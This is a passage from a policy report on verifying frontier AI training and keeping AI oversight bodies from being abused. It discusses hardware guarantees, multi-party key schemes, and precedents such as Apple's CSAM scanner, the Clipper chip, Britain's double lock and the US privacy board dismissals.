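The table combines these ratings with Shavit's judgment on zero-knowledge proofs.

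| Method | What the inspector learns | Main cost | State of readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-knowledge proof of a whole training run | Only that the statement is true | Enormous extra computation | Unusable for the largest models |
| Attestation by AI chips | Which software ran | Low on chips that have the feature; older chips may need replacing | On sale, but not proven for large clusters or against states |
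| Re-running segments | Whether the run passed, plus hashes and chip numbers | Storing copies of the weights, repeating some training | Needs research |
| FlexHEG | The signed claim | New hardware | Needs research |
| Visits to data centres | The site, the equipment and whatever staff show | Inspectors' time | Possible now |
| Interviews and whistleblowers | Whatever people choose to tell | Low | Possible now, with uncertain results |

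The checking methods that are ready to use now reveal the most. An AI oversight body that opened tomorrow would have to rely on site visits, company records and conversations, and would learn commercial secrets from them. It could reduce this exposure by having sampled chips sent to a neutral place, as Shavit suggests for developers who do not want inspectors in their buildings.

No finished FlexHEG device exists, so its cost is unknown. Petrie and Aarne guess that developers would tolerate a cost increase of 1–2% in ordinary conditions, 5% if regulators required it and 20% if leaders gave strong support. Building the system into new AI chips and waiting for them to replace the old ones would take 3.7 to 7.9 years, so work that began in 2026 would reach most frontier computing between about 2030 and 2034. Adding parts to existing chips would be quicker, but an attacker might find those parts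 easier to separate from the chip. Shavit's method also has running costs, because the developer must keep saved copies of a model until inspectors come, and each copy of a large model may take up terabytes.

Tools for checking how people use a finished model are further along. In *Beyond Training* (September 2026), Ansari rated twenty of them and found that fifteen already have a commercial basis in production. That rating means that a major provider uses the underlying technology. It does not mean that the tool would satisfy a regulator. None of the twenty was adequate against a highly capable state running the model itself.

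These tools check how people use a model, so they can expose what individuals typed into it, whereas checking a training run exposes a company's work. Ansari notes that the law on such monitoring lags behind the technology. The checks that are easiest to introduce soon could therefore do more harm to the public than checks on training if a later government repurposed them.

### Changing the question

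All these methods protect a developer's secrets while an office asks a particular question, but they do not limit which questions the office may ask, or how often. For example, suppose a developer claims that a model used fewer than $10^{26}$ operations. If the office may change the threshold at will, it can ask whether the total is below half that figure, then below a quarter or three quarters, halving the remaining range each time. After ten questions, it knows the total to within a thousandth of the original range, even though each check revealed only a yes or no.

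Even a single answer can do harm if the question is improper. A government could ask whether a lab trained its model on the writings of a banned party, or whether a named customer used a certain chip last month. The cluster or the guarantee processor would answer correctly and leak nothing else, even though the body that owned it had completely changed its purpose. Baker and colleagues acknowledge that verification without adequate restraint could concentrate information and power. They recommend confining it to large-scale computing and requiring several parties to approve any enforcement.

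Apple came close to putting a system with this weakness on more than a billion devices. In August 2021 it announced a plan to detect known images of child sexual abuse among photos users were uploading to iCloud. The phone would compute a perceptual hash of each photo. Unlike the hashes in Shavit's scheme, a perceptual hash is supposed to stay the same when somebody resizes or re-encodes the picture. The phone would compare each photo's hash with a list of hashes of known abuse images and attach an encrypted "safety voucher" to the upload. Apple's *Expanded Protections for Children Technology Summary* explained that the company could read vouchers for matching photos only once an account passed a threshold number of matches. Below that threshold, Apple would learn nothing about the photos from the vouchers.

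Apple added further safeguards after criticism. According to ITPro's *Apple shifts stance on CSAM scanning following widespread criticism* (CSAM stands for child sexual abuse material), it first planned to use hashes from the US clearinghouse alone, then decided to require agreement between organisations in more than one country. Apple also published the threshold, which its threat model (Apple, 2021) initially set at 30 matches, a deliberately cautious figure. As Educated Guesswork described, a second, separate hash would then filter out false matches, and an employee would look at low-resolution copies before Apple reported anyone.

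Fourteen computer scientists and security experts examined the plan two months later. Abelson, Anderson and colleagues (2021), in *Bugs in our Pockets*, accepted that Apple had put some of the best people in the field on the problem, and still judged the result unsafe. They attacked each safeguard by asking who could change it:

- Apple enforced the two-country rule itself, so it could drop the rule everywhere or in one country. It had already moved its Chinese users' iCloud data to centres under a state-owned company's control, and had removed an opposition voting app from its Russian store.
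- Two countries can act together. If Russia and Belarus submitted the same list, Apple would have to accept it or redefine what counted as a separate jurisdiction.
- The threshold was a number in Apple's software. A government that could press Apple to add other images could also press it to accept fewer than thirty matches.
- Only photos on their way to iCloud were in scope, but a small change would let the scanner report any targeted image on the phone.

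The list was also very hard to audit, because publishing abuse images is a crime. An outside auditor might confirm that an entry appeared on two countries' lists, but would still have to trust that the entry was what its suppliers claimed.

Abelson and colleagues argue that even a limited scanner with safeguards adds danger, although Apple writes the phone's software and could install a scanner by update at any time. They point out that the EU, the UK and Australia already had laws under which authorities could make companies redirect existing scanning technology. If a company can say that it has no scanner, a government that wants one must get somebody to build it, but once the company has a scanner, it can only refuse to add to the list of material it searches for. Singapore's tracing app had the same weakness.

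Apple postponed the plan in September 2021 and confirmed in December 2022 that it had dropped it, according to TidBITS's *Apple Explains Pullback from CSAM Photo-Scanning* (2023). The company said it could protect children "without companies combing through personal data", in a statement quoted in KSL NewsRadio's *Apple abandons controversial plan to check iOS devices and iCloud photos*. Apple gave fuller reasons in 2023, when a child safety group pressed it. Erik Neuenschwander, its director of user privacy, said the tool could create new openings for data thieves and lead to bulk surveillance. He also expected demands to search other encrypted messaging systems and other kinds of content, according to IAPP's *Apple details CSAM scanning halt* (2023).

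The plan has no grade on the outcome scale because the scanning never went into service and no government tried to add an image to the list. The withdrawal shows that the company that designed the safeguards came to share its critics' main objection, although it also had a reputation for privacy to protect. The withdrawal doesn't show that the safeguards would have failed, since they were never used. Dropping the plan may have left abuse images in iCloud that the scanner would have found.

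Some of the critique does not apply to AI. Abelson and colleagues objected above all to searching everyone's private devices without suspicion, whereas FlexHEG would sit in data centres owned by companies. But an AI check could be changed in the same ways. The compute limit is a number, like the threshold of thirty matches, and the list of forbidden training methods or data could grow, like the list of hashes. Having two friendly governments approve the changes would have the same weakness as Apple's two-country rule.

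### Fixing the question in advance

Unlike Apple, an AI oversight body can publish many of its rules. The limit on a training run and the code that adds up the operations are not secret. The body could publish its checking program and lodge the program's hash with a court before any inspection. The trusted cluster would then attest to the program it was about to run, and the developer would load its transcript only if the hash matched. Otherwise, the developer could refuse to hand anything over, and sue.

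The same procedure is much weaker for tests of dangerous capabilities. An office that checks whether a model can help make biological weapons cannot publish all its questions, for much the same reason that nobody can publish abuse images. It could give a sealed copy to a judge or an expert with security clearance, who would confirm that the questions are about biology. Developers would then have to trust that person's judgment, and the cryptography would show only that nobody swapped the questions afterwards.

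Designers can also leave capabilities out. If a guarantee processor can only sign statements, a later controller cannot use it to shut down a cluster, although that controller could still punish a company for failing to produce a statement. Limiting how many claims an office may request per model would stop it from narrowing down a secret figure through repeated questions. Petrie and colleagues list "irrevocably allowed workloads" among the possible rule sets, meaning kinds of computing that the device would always permit. This guarantee holds only as long as later updates cannot override it. But if one of the permitted workloads then turned out to be dangerous, no update could block it, and the office would need some other way to stop it.

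## Does requiring several parties to agree prevent abuse?

A guarantee processor in an AI chip accepts any update that carries the right signature. If one official holds the signing key, a government can change the rules by replacing that official. Requiring several parties to sign prevents this only if the other parties might refuse, which depends more on who chose them than on how many there are.

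### Ways to divide a decision

The simplest form of joint approval is the two-person rule. In an American Minuteman missile control centre, two officers must turn their keys at the same moment, and the switches are too far apart for one person to reach both. The rule guards against a rogue officer but not against a bad order, because both officers answer to the same commander.

Cryptographers can split a key so that each part is useless alone. To split a key between two people, a computer generates a random number of the same length, gives it to one person, and gives the other the result of combining it with the key. The two people can reconstruct the key from their parts, but if either part is lost, the key cannot be recovered.

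Threshold approval avoids that fragility by letting any $k$ of $n$ holders act. Adi Shamir published the standard method for sharing a secret this way in 1979. For a threshold of two, the secret is the height at which a straight line crosses the vertical axis. Suppose the secret is 7 and the line is $y = 7 + 3x$. Three holders receive the points (1, 10), (2, 13) and (3, 16). Any two of them can draw the line and find the 7, but a line through a single point could cross the axis anywhere. A threshold of three uses a parabola, which takes three points to determine. Real systems do the arithmetic with remainders after division by a large prime, so that one point reveals nothing about the secret.

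A chip can also enforce a threshold by counting signatures, with no shared secret. This matters for abuse because a signature approves one particular action, whereas when holders rebuild a key, whoever receives it can use it again without asking them again.

Laws can also divide decisions. They can require a judge's approval before an official acts. Some treaties give each of $n$ states a veto, which is a threshold of $n$ out of $n$.

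### Five key holders

Suppose five people hold keys to the imaginary Model Safety Office's licence server, and each has a probability of 0.2 of falling under the control of somebody who wants to misuse it. If three must agree and each falls independently of the others, the chance of abuse is

$$\binom{5}{3}(0.2)^3(0.8)^2+\binom{5}{4}(0.2)^4(0.8)+(0.2)^5\approx 0.058$$

If three of five key holders must agree, and each independently has a 20% chance of being compromised, the chance that at least three are compromised is 5.8%, against 20% for a single key holder. But if one government appoints all five and they are all compromised together, the chance is 20% again.

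Raising the threshold makes both abuse and ordinary work harder. The last column of this table assumes that each holder independently has a 20% chance of refusing or being absent when the office proposes something legitimate.

| Signatures needed, out of five | Abuse succeeds, holders independent | Abuse succeeds, holders fall together | Legitimate action blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67% | 20% | 0.03% |
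| 2 | 26% | 20% | 0.7% |
| 3 | 5.8% | 20% | 5.8% |
| 4 | 0.7% | 20% | 26% |
| 5 | 0.03% | 20% | 67% |

In practice, key holders' decisions are usually partly correlated. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a single event, such as a purge or a national emergency, makes all five act the same way, and otherwise they act independently. The chance of abuse with a threshold of three rises only from 5.8% to 7.2%. With a threshold of five, it rises from 0.03% to 2%, more than sixtyfold. Nearly all the apparent protection from requiring unanimity depends on the key holders being independent, so a designer who requires it should worry most about what they have in common.

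The figure of 0.2 is only an illustration, and nobody can measure the true value in advance. The comparison between the columns would still hold with a different value.

### The Clipper chip

In April 1993 the Clinton administration announced a chip that would encrypt telephone calls but still let police with a wiretap order listen. The National Security Agency, the American signals intelligence agency, had designed the chip and kept its cipher secret. Each chip had its own permanent key, split into two parts. One part went to NIST, the agency that now houses the American centre for testing AI models, and the other to a division of the Treasury. To decode calls, police would have to show both agencies that they had legal authority, then combine the two parts.

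Splitting the keys between two agencies would have stopped a corrupt clerk in either one from handing them over alone. But both agencies belonged to the executive branch, as did the federal police who wanted to listen. If each agency had a 20% chance of being captured, the chance of both being captured would be 4% if they were independent, but could be as high as 20% if they answered to the same president. Under the Justice Department's procedures for releasing keys, a violation of those procedures would not be grounds for excluding the evidence from a trial. Because the chip's key was permanent, one release would open every recorded call on that phone, including calls from before the wiretap order.

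The chip failed for other reasons as well. NIST received more than 300 public comments on the plan, nearly all hostile. Foreign customers had little reason to buy a telephone that the US government could tap, and anyone with something to hide could use different encryption. In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T Bell Laboratories, found that users could also bypass the police access. The chip would start a call only after checking a data field containing the information police needed to decode it, but the checksum protecting that field was only 16 bits long. A user could try random fields until one passed, after about 65,000 attempts, and then hold an encrypted conversation that the police could not decode.

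The Justice Department ordered about 9,000 Clipper telephones to start a market, but few other buyers followed. The government had given up on the chip by 1996, though it promoted other key-escrow schemes for several years. Clipper has no grade on the outcome scale because it ended before either agency was tested on whether it would refuse an improper request.

### The British double lock

In Britain, under the Investigatory Powers Act 2016, a minister who wants to intercept somebody's communications needs approval from a judicial commissioner, a serving or former senior judge, before the warrant takes effect. In urgent cases the interception can begin first, and a commissioner must review it within three working days. For most police hacking of phones and computers, a chief officer takes the minister's place. The commissioner applies the standards of judicial review to the case for the warrant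 rather than deciding the matter afresh. If the commissioner refuses, the applicant can ask the Investigatory Powers Commissioner, who leads the judicial commissioners, to decide again.

Refusals are rare. The table uses the 2024 counts in IPCO's *Annual Report of the Investigatory Powers Commissioner 2024* (2025). The percentages and the total are calculated from those counts.

| Type of application | Considered | Refused | Share refused |
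|---|---|---|---|
| Targeted interception | 3,059 | 1 | 0.03% |
| Targeted equipment interference (hacking) | 3,036 | 8 | 0.26% |
| Keeping legally privileged material | 144 | 3 | 2.1% |
| Bulk personal datasets, by class | 90 | 1 | 1.1% |
| Other types with a refusal count | 886 | 0 | 0% |
| Total | 7,215 | 13 | 0.18% |

In another 93 cases the commissioners asked for more information, and most of those applicants won approval by supplying it or revising the request. Together, the refusals and these 93 cases made up roughly 1.5% of applications. These figures exclude the far more numerous requests for communications data, the records of who contacted whom, which mostly go to the office's own staff. The 13 refusals come closest to the "attempted and blocked" grade, but it is unclear from the counts whether anyone was attempting misuse or had just written a poor application.

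The commissioners who give the second approval are only partly independent of the government. They are senior judges, many of them retired, who have little left to gain from pleasing a minister. But the Prime Minister appoints them for limited terms, and in 2025 he appointed two new commissioners and gave three others a further three years (IPCO, 2025). The Home Secretary, who signs many of the warrants, sets their office's budget, which fell by about 4% to £15.31 million for 2025/26. IPCO warned that further cuts could mean fewer or shallower inspections.

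The commissioner has also had trouble getting information. In 2023 the Foreign Secretary refused to hand over certain documents, the first such refusal by any public authority. The commissioner challenged the refusal and received the documents in September 2024. A general election had changed the government two months earlier, so the challenge may be only part of the explanation.

The double lock also controls the collection of data much better than what happens to it afterwards. The commissioner's report for 2025, published on 29 October 2026, criticised GCHQ for losing track of thousands of storage devices. Some may hold data obtained under the Act, according to *British spy agency cannot account for thousands of data storage devices* (Martin, 2026).

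### European overseers in the US Treasury

After the September 2001 attacks, the US Treasury began to subpoena records from SWIFT, a Belgian cooperative that carries payment messages between banks, to trace terrorist money. Newspapers revealed this Terrorist Finance Tracking Program in June 2006. By then SWIFT had negotiated a safeguard that let its representatives watch the Treasury's searches and stop them.

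SWIFT later reorganised its storage and stopped copying messages between European banks to its American centre. This gave European governments leverage, because the Treasury now needed Europe's agreement to get those messages. The European Parliament rejected a first deal in February 2010 and accepted a revised one that July. The revised agreement allows searches only when there is already reason to link the subject to terrorism. Independent overseers, including one appointed by the European Commission, may question any search as it happens and block it. The United States must agree to the Commission's choice and grant the security clearance, so it has some say over who oversees its searches.

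The joint EU-US reviews under the agreement record searches that overseers questioned and a much smaller number that they blocked, typically because the search terms were too broad. The Treasury ran more than a thousand searches a month, so only a tiny share were blocked. The blocked searches are still better evidence than Clipper offers, because an outsider with different interests sat next to the analysts and sometimes stopped them.

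Another check in the same agreement worked badly at first. Europol must verify each American request for a batch of data before SWIFT hands it over. Europol's data protection supervisors reported in 2011 that the requests were too abstract for Europol to judge, and that American officials had given some of the supporting information orally. Europol had approved every request anyway. A party's approval is a meaningful check only if that party has enough information to judge the request.

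In September 2013, press reports based on Edward Snowden's documents claimed that the National Security Agency had been accessing SWIFT's network by other means. The European Parliament called for suspending the agreement, but the Commission concluded that it had no evidence of a breach. If the reports were right, the overseers who could stop a search at the Treasury had no influence over the NSA's access, which did not go through the Treasury's system.

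### What does a low refusal rate show?

Suppose a share $q$ of applications deserve refusal and a reviewer catches each of those with probability $d$. If the reviewer never turns down a good application, the refusal rate is

$$r = q \times d$$

Britain's 0.18% refusal rate could mean that 0.18% of applications were bad and the commissioners caught them all, or that 18% were bad and they caught one in a hundred. We therefore can't tell from the rate whether applicants were careful or commissioners approved applications without proper scrutiny. Low rates over more years don't resolve this. Refusals were also few in 2023, "consistent with previous years", according to IPCO's *Publication of Investigatory Powers Commissioner’s 2023 Annual Report* (2025).

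There are reasons to expect $q$ to be small. Applicants know that a judge will read the file, so their own lawyers drop or repair weak cases first. A reviewer who deterred every bad application would have none to refuse. The 93 requests for clarification also show that some commissioners read closely enough to find gaps. Commissioners refused eight hacking applications and one interception application, out of nearly equal numbers of each. If both types had the same underlying refusal rate, a split that lopsided would occur by chance about 4% of the time. Commissioners were probably telling applications apart, though nine refusals are thin evidence.

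Assurances from the people under review are weak evidence. In *Security Minister speech at the IPCO Conference*, Jarvis (2026) said that "The Commissioner is no rubber stamp", but the commissioner checks the Home Office, among other bodies, and a minister would have as much reason to praise a reviewer who never objected. The 393 inspections that the commissioner's office carried out after the event in 2024 are better evidence, although the inspectors work for the same commissioner.

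An oversight body could measure $d$ directly by planting faulty requests among the real ones, as airports test baggage screeners with dummy weapons. If reviewers caught 36 of 40 planted requests, $d$ would be about 0.9, and a low refusal rate would mean that few real requests were bad. If they caught only four, a low refusal rate would reveal little about how many real requests were bad. The planted requests would have to resemble plausible abuses, such as a search for a minister's critic backed by otherwise tidy paperwork, and reviewers would have to be unaware of when they were being tested.

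### Who signs a new rule for the chips?

FlexHEG's designers leave open who would control its rules. Petrie and colleagues suggest that chips could require several states to approve certain actions, such as starting a large training run. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) works out how states might approve changes to the rules themselves.

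In the basic scheme, a small set of "approvers", probably major states or blocs, would each hold a signing key. The factory would build the matching public keys into every guarantee processor, which would accept a rule change only if all the approvers had signed it. Each version of the rules would expire after perhaps three months. If the approvers could not agree on a new version by then, a smaller group, such as a majority, could extend the current one.

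Requiring unanimity would make it hard for any state to build its own political aims into the world's chips. But the approver least worried about AI risk would limit how strict the rules can be, and the rules would change slowly in a fast-moving field. Aarne and Petrie accept both drawbacks, though they can be large. If each of five approvers independently refuses or is absent with probability 0.2, a justified new rule fails 67% of the time.

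The extension rule is meant to stop a disagreement from causing a shutdown, but a shutdown can still happen if too few parties sign. If three of the five must sign an extension and each independently fails to with probability 0.2, every chip locks in 5.8% of quarters, which gives about a 21% chance of at least one global shutdown in a year. States would normally have strong reasons to sign, so 0.2 is much too pessimistic for quiet times, but it may not be for a crisis between two of the approvers.

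Every choice of who may extend the rules gives somebody a new way to abuse them.

| Arrangement | Who can add a restriction | Who can stop every chip | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| All approvers sign updates, no extensions | All together | Any one, by withholding a signature | One state can hold the rest to ransom |
| All sign updates, any one can extend | All together | All together | One state can secretly keep its own chips on the old rules |
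| All sign updates, a majority can extend | All together | Enough states to deny a majority | With three approvers, two can threaten the third |
| $k$ of $n$ votes for updates, no extensions | Any $k$ | Any $n-k+1$ | A coalition can target one state |
| No compulsory updates | Nobody | Nobody | No way to force a repair or a new safety rule |

Withholding a signature normally hurts the state that does it, since its own chips lock as well. Aarne and Petrie warn that a state that had secretly found a way around the locks on its own hardware could refuse every update and extension until its rivals' chips stopped working. They suggest preventing secret extensions by keeping each approver's signing key inside a guarantee processor that numbers everything it signs, so that a state could not sign two conflicting versions. They leave the details to further research.

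Requiring only $k$ of $n$ votes would let the rules change faster, but a coalition could use this rule to slow down a type of chip that mostly one country uses, or to force a leading country to share its technology. A state is safe from this only if it can block a change alone, which takes $n-k+1$ votes. Aarne and Petrie give the number as $n-k$, which is one too few. With five votes and a threshold of three, for example, a state with two votes cannot stop the other three from passing a change. Aarne and Petrie expect major states to insist on a veto. They also expect a state with several votes to make its representatives vote together, so splitting its votes among many people would not make the votes independent.

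The same scheme works differently for a power to switch chips off. Aarne and Petrie propose that a running licence signed by any one of several major states could be enough, so a chip would be switched off only if every state refused. This makes wrongful shutdowns rarer but wrongful licences more common, and designers have to decide which mistake they fear more. If each of five states independently had a 0.2 chance of wrongly refusing a licence, all five would do so 0.03% of the time. If each had a 0.2 chance of wrongly granting one, a smuggler would get a licence from at least one of them 67% of the time.

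Requiring several parties to approve also gives little protection if one of them designs the system and can hide a weakness in it. The National Security Agency designed Clipper's cipher, and Aarne and Petrie cite speculation that the agency had planted weaknesses in two other American encryption standards. For countries that cannot agree on one design, they suggest two guarantee processors, one made by each bloc, with the device locking if their outputs differ. Neither bloc could then use a hidden flaw in its own processor to pass a false claim. A bloc that could make its own processor misbehave on command could still lock the device, so the arrangement protects the truth of the claims better than the owner's ability to keep computing.

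### Which parties are separate enough?

Parties that would block one abuse may agree to another. The United States and China would probably each stop the other from building an advantage for itself into the chips, but they might both sign a rule that kept smaller countries out of frontier AI. Aarne and Petrie propose letting smaller states form a bloc with its own approver's key, so they could veto such a rule if their governments stayed united.

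Neither kind of state key protects citizens against their own government. Two rival states could each agree to let the other censor models at home, since neither would be harmed by the other's censorship. Two governments could have made a similar deal under Apple's two-country rule for its photo scanner. Aarne and Petrie concede that requiring a licence from the government where a chip operates would give that government substantially more power over individual users. As a partial remedy, they propose permanently allowing any computation on small clusters with limited network connections, a permission that no later set of signatures could remove. They admit that this would be technically very difficult to build into early versions.

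Within one country, a minister and a director the minister appointed are nearly a single party. A judge with secure tenure is more independent, as the British commissioners are, but can approve only what the file contains. A nominee of the opposition parties would lose something if the government used an AI oversight body against its critics. Companies have the clearest stakes, but a developer would resist improper blocks on its own model and most proper ones too, while its competitors might welcome either. Amazon was one such competitor in the dispute over Claude Fable.

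Multi-party control also covers only acts that need a signature. A director can leave one company's model waiting for months, or never test a friend's, without anyone's consent. A law could deal with the delay by clearing a model automatically after sixty days unless enough key holders signed a block. Under that rule, dangerous models could be released because key holders were absent or timid. If each of five holders independently failed to sign with probability 0.2, a model that deserved blocking would be released 67% of the time if all five signatures were required, and 5.8% of the time if three were.

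## Do independent boards survive a hostile government?

Several key holders protect against abuse only if some of them are free to refuse. Britain's judicial commissioners owe some of that freedom to their careers as senior judges. Members of an oversight board usually have to get it from the law that creates the board, and seven features of that law matter most:

- Appointment decides whom the members owe their jobs to. A legislature's consent, or a cap on members from one party, brings in people the country's leader would not have chosen.
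- Fixed terms, if staggered, stop a newly elected government from replacing everybody at once.
- Removal protection lets the government dismiss a member only for stated causes, such as neglect of duty. Without it, a six-year term is only an upper limit.
- A separate budget makes it harder to punish the board by cutting its staff.
- Access to records lets members check what officials tell them.
- The power to publish lets members take a disagreement to the public without anyone's permission.
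- The power to block lets the board stop an action itself, when otherwise it would have to persuade somebody else to do so.

### The American privacy board

The US Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board reviews whether counterterrorism programmes respect people's rights. Congress created it in 2004 on the recommendation of the 9/11 Commission and placed it inside the White House, where the president could dismiss its members at will. In 2007 White House officials made more than 200 changes to the board's first annual report, and its only Democrat, Lanny Davis, resigned.

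Congress then moved the board out of the White House. Under the 2007 law it has five members, at most three of them from one party, whom the president nominates and the Senate confirms for staggered six-year terms. Intelligence agencies must open their records to the board, which publishes what secrecy rules allow but cannot stop a programme.

The old members' terms ended in January 2008, and the Senate confirmed no successors until August 2012. The board therefore had no members for much of the life of the phone records programme that later made it well known. Section 215 of the Patriot Act let the FBI obtain business records relevant to an authorised terrorism investigation. From 2006 the National Security Agency used it to collect records of most Americans' phone calls every day, with the approval of a secret court. Edward Snowden, an agency contractor, exposed this in June 2013.

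The board's report of January 2014 found, by three votes to two, that the programme had no adequate legal basis. The majority gave four main reasons:

1. The records had no connection to any particular FBI investigation when the agency collected them.
2. Calling all phone records "relevant" emptied the word of meaning.
3. The law covered existing records and did not authorise a daily order for records that companies had yet to create.
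4. The law let the FBI collect records, and the National Security Agency is a different body.

The majority also found no case involving a threat to the United States in which the programme had made a concrete difference to the outcome. The dissenters thought the government's reading was reasonable and wanted to keep the programme with tighter limits.

In June 2015 Congress passed the USA Freedom Act, which ended bulk collection and left the records with the phone companies. It is hard to say how much the board contributed to this. A review group appointed by President Obama had also recommended change, and a federal appeals court had ruled the programme unlawful that May. Section 215 was due to expire on 1 June, so members of Congress who wanted to keep any of it had to vote. A reform bill had failed in the Senate the previous November, ten months after the board's report, when the expiry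 date was still months away.

The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board was useful again in February 2020, when it reported that the narrower replacement for the NSA's bulk phone records program had cost about $100 million and had given the FBI new information only twice. The NSA had already shut the replacement program down, and Congress let Section 215 of the Patriot Act lapse the next month.

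The board needs three members for a quorum. It had no quorum from early 2017 to October 2018 or for part of 2021 and early 2022, and it lost its quorum again in January 2025. Counting the years after 2008 when it had no members, the board has lacked a quorum for a little under half of the time since January 2008. Most of these gaps happened because presidents of both parties were slow to nominate members, and the Senate added to the delay.

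### The dismissals of 2025

In January 2025 the Trump administration asked the board's three Democrats to resign. Travis LeBlanc and Edward Felten received emails on 21 January giving them two days to do so, according to JURIST's *US federal judge rules civil liberties oversight board members were improperly fired* (2025), and were fired when they did not. The third, Sharon Bradford Franklin, was about to finish her term. This left one Republican on the board.

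LeBlanc and Felten sued. The 2007 law lists no causes for dismissal, so they had to show that Congress had implied a limit. Judge Reggie Walton of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia agreed in May 2025 and ordered their reinstatement. His opinion in *LeBlanc v. United States Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board* described a nonpartisan board of experts whose task was to analyse and report. Nonprofit Issues' *DC Court voids termination of directors* quotes his conclusion that the board's "structure and function clearly indicate" that Congress meant to restrict removal.

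On 1 July 2025, three D.C. Circuit judges suspended the trial judge's order in *LeBlanc v. United States Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board*. According to Bloomberg Law, they reasoned that a law must explicitly restrict the president's removal power, and that the board's statute does not. Two of the judges, Katsas and Rao, later upheld the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic.

Each side drew its best evidence from the 2007 rewrite. The members pointed out that Congress had given them staggered, fixed terms and deleted the words about serving at the president's "pleasure" and under his supervision (MLex's *PCLOB members tell US appeals court Congress insulated board from presidential control* (2025)). The Justice Department replied that Congress had written no clear protection, and found it implausible that such an extensive rewrite had created one (MLex's *DOJ tells appeals court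 Congress did not grant PCLOB members removal protections* (2025)). The deletion must have meant something, but Congress did not include a clause listing causes for dismissal, which it had known how to write since 1914.

The D.C. Circuit put the appeal on hold until the Supreme Court decided a larger case about removal (Al-Mateen, Shuchart and colleagues, 2025, *LeBlanc v. United States Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board*). The appeals court heard argument on 17 November 2026. The members' lawyer again relied on the board's move out of the White House and the deleted clause (Mathur-Ashton, 2026, *Privacy Board Dems Say Congress Blocked Firing By Trump*). The case is still undecided.

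### Trump v. Slaughter

The larger case concerned the FTC, whose five commissioners serve seven-year terms. Its founding law let the president remove them only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office", and the Supreme Court upheld that limit in *Humphrey's Executor v. United States* in 1935. Many later agencies copied the design. In March 2025 Trump fired the commission's two Democrats, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, because their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities. On 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled six to three in *Trump v. Slaughter* that he could do so, overruling *Humphrey's Executor*.

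Chief Justice John Roberts based the majority opinion on accountability. He reasoned that the Constitution gives executive power to one president, who cannot carry out the laws alone. Officials act on the president's behalf, so he must be able to remove those he can no longer answer for. Voters then know whom to blame when officials use power badly. Roberts also argued that independent agencies do not escape politics, because freedom from the president tends to make them more dependent on Congress. He found that the FTC plainly exercises executive power, because it writes binding rules, decides cases in-house and sues companies in the name of the United States.

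The accountability argument has some force for oversight bodies, because removal protection keeps in office whoever is already there. William Humphrey, the commissioner in the 1935 case, had called the FTC "an instrument of oppression" before Roosevelt fired him. Justice Neil Gorsuch adds in his concurrence that Humphrey had close connections to lumber interests that the commission had investigated. Likewise, if a government filled an AI commission with people who misused it, the next government might be unable to remove them.

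Justice Sonia Sotomayor answered in dissent that accountability is one value among several, including stability and impartial administration. Presidents already influenced these agencies by choosing their chairs and shaping their budgets, and the FTC's priorities had changed from one administration to the next. She also explained that a board's other protections depend on limits on removal. Without those limits, a president can get around a rule on party balance by firing every member from the other party, can end a seven-year term in its first month, and could dismiss enough members to leave a commission with only its chair.

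The FTC's record in 2026 supports her. Two days after the ruling, it proposed its policy on AI bias with no Democrat on the commission to object. Voters also can't assign blame for what they don't see, and few would notice that a model had sat in a testing queue for six months. A second-term president does not have to face them again.

Gorsuch joined the majority but worried about the power it had given the president. Congress let these agencies write rules and judge disputes on the assumption that the president would not control them, and now he does. Gorsuch wrote that a company out of favour might fend off one agency's investigation but then face a new rule from the FTC, a case before the workplace safety agency and a prosecution for a crime that the securities regulator had defined. Congress would probably need two-thirds of both houses to take the powers back over a veto.

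### The Federal Reserve exception

On the same day, in *Trump v. Cook* (2026), the Supreme Court refused by five votes to four to suspend a trial court order that kept Lisa Cook in office as a governor of the Federal Reserve, the US central bank. Governors serve staggered 14-year terms, and Cook's runs to 2038 (Mayer Brown's *Supreme Court Blocks President From Firing Federal Reserve Governor Lisa Cook* (2026)). Trump had tried to remove her in August 2025 over allegations that she committed mortgage fraud before taking office. He had not given her proper notice or a chance to answer. Roberts wrote that accepting the government's arguments would "transform the Federal Reserve's for-cause protection into at-will employment" (Gibson Dunn's *Supreme Court Allows Federal Reserve Governor To Remain In Office* (2026)).

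Lawyers disagree about how much this settled. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026) says the court held the protection constitutional, while the National Law Review's *Supreme Court Slaughters Humprey’s Executor* (2026) treats the constitutional question as still open. Sotomayor, who had no reason to exaggerate the exception, also took Cook's case to mean that protection remains permissible. The exception rests on the history of the First and Second Banks of the United States, the Federal Reserve's early predecessors, which were never fully under presidential control. Sotomayor asked why the same reasoning should stop at monetary policy, and the majority did not say how closely another agency would have to resemble those banks.

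### Hungary's commissioner

European law requires some regulators to be independent of their governments. András Jóri began a six-year term as Hungary's data protection commissioner in September 2008. Viktor Orbán's government then replaced his office with a new authority under a new constitution, ending his term on 31 December 2011, nearly three years early. Nobody accused him of misconduct or formally dismissed him.

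The European Commission took Hungary to the EU's Court of Justice, which ruled in April 2014 that Hungary had broken the EU law requiring data protection authorities to act with "complete independence". The court reasoned that if a government could end a regulator's term early, the regulator might start complying with the government's wishes in advance to avoid removal. Hungary was free to reorganise the office, but it could have let Jóri finish his term.

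Jóri did not get his post back. The judgment came 27 months after he left, when his term had only about five months to run. The government later apologised and paid him compensation, but its chosen successor kept the job. In January 2022 the new authority reported that it had found nothing unlawful in the state's use of Pegasus, spyware that had turned up on journalists' phones. Hungarian law gives ministers such wide surveillance powers that Jóri might have had to reach the same conclusion.

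The GDPR has since made the protection more explicit by allowing governments to dismiss members of a data protection authority only for serious misconduct or because they no longer meet the conditions for the job. The EU's AI Act offers weaker protection. It requires national authorities to act independently and without bias but contains no rule on dismissal, and the office that supervises the largest models is part of the European Commission.

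### Axon's ethics board

Company boards are not even created by statute. Axon, which makes Tasers and police body cameras, set up an AI ethics board in 2018. The board could advise and publish but could not block the company's decisions. In 2019 it recommended against putting face recognition on body cameras, and the company agreed.

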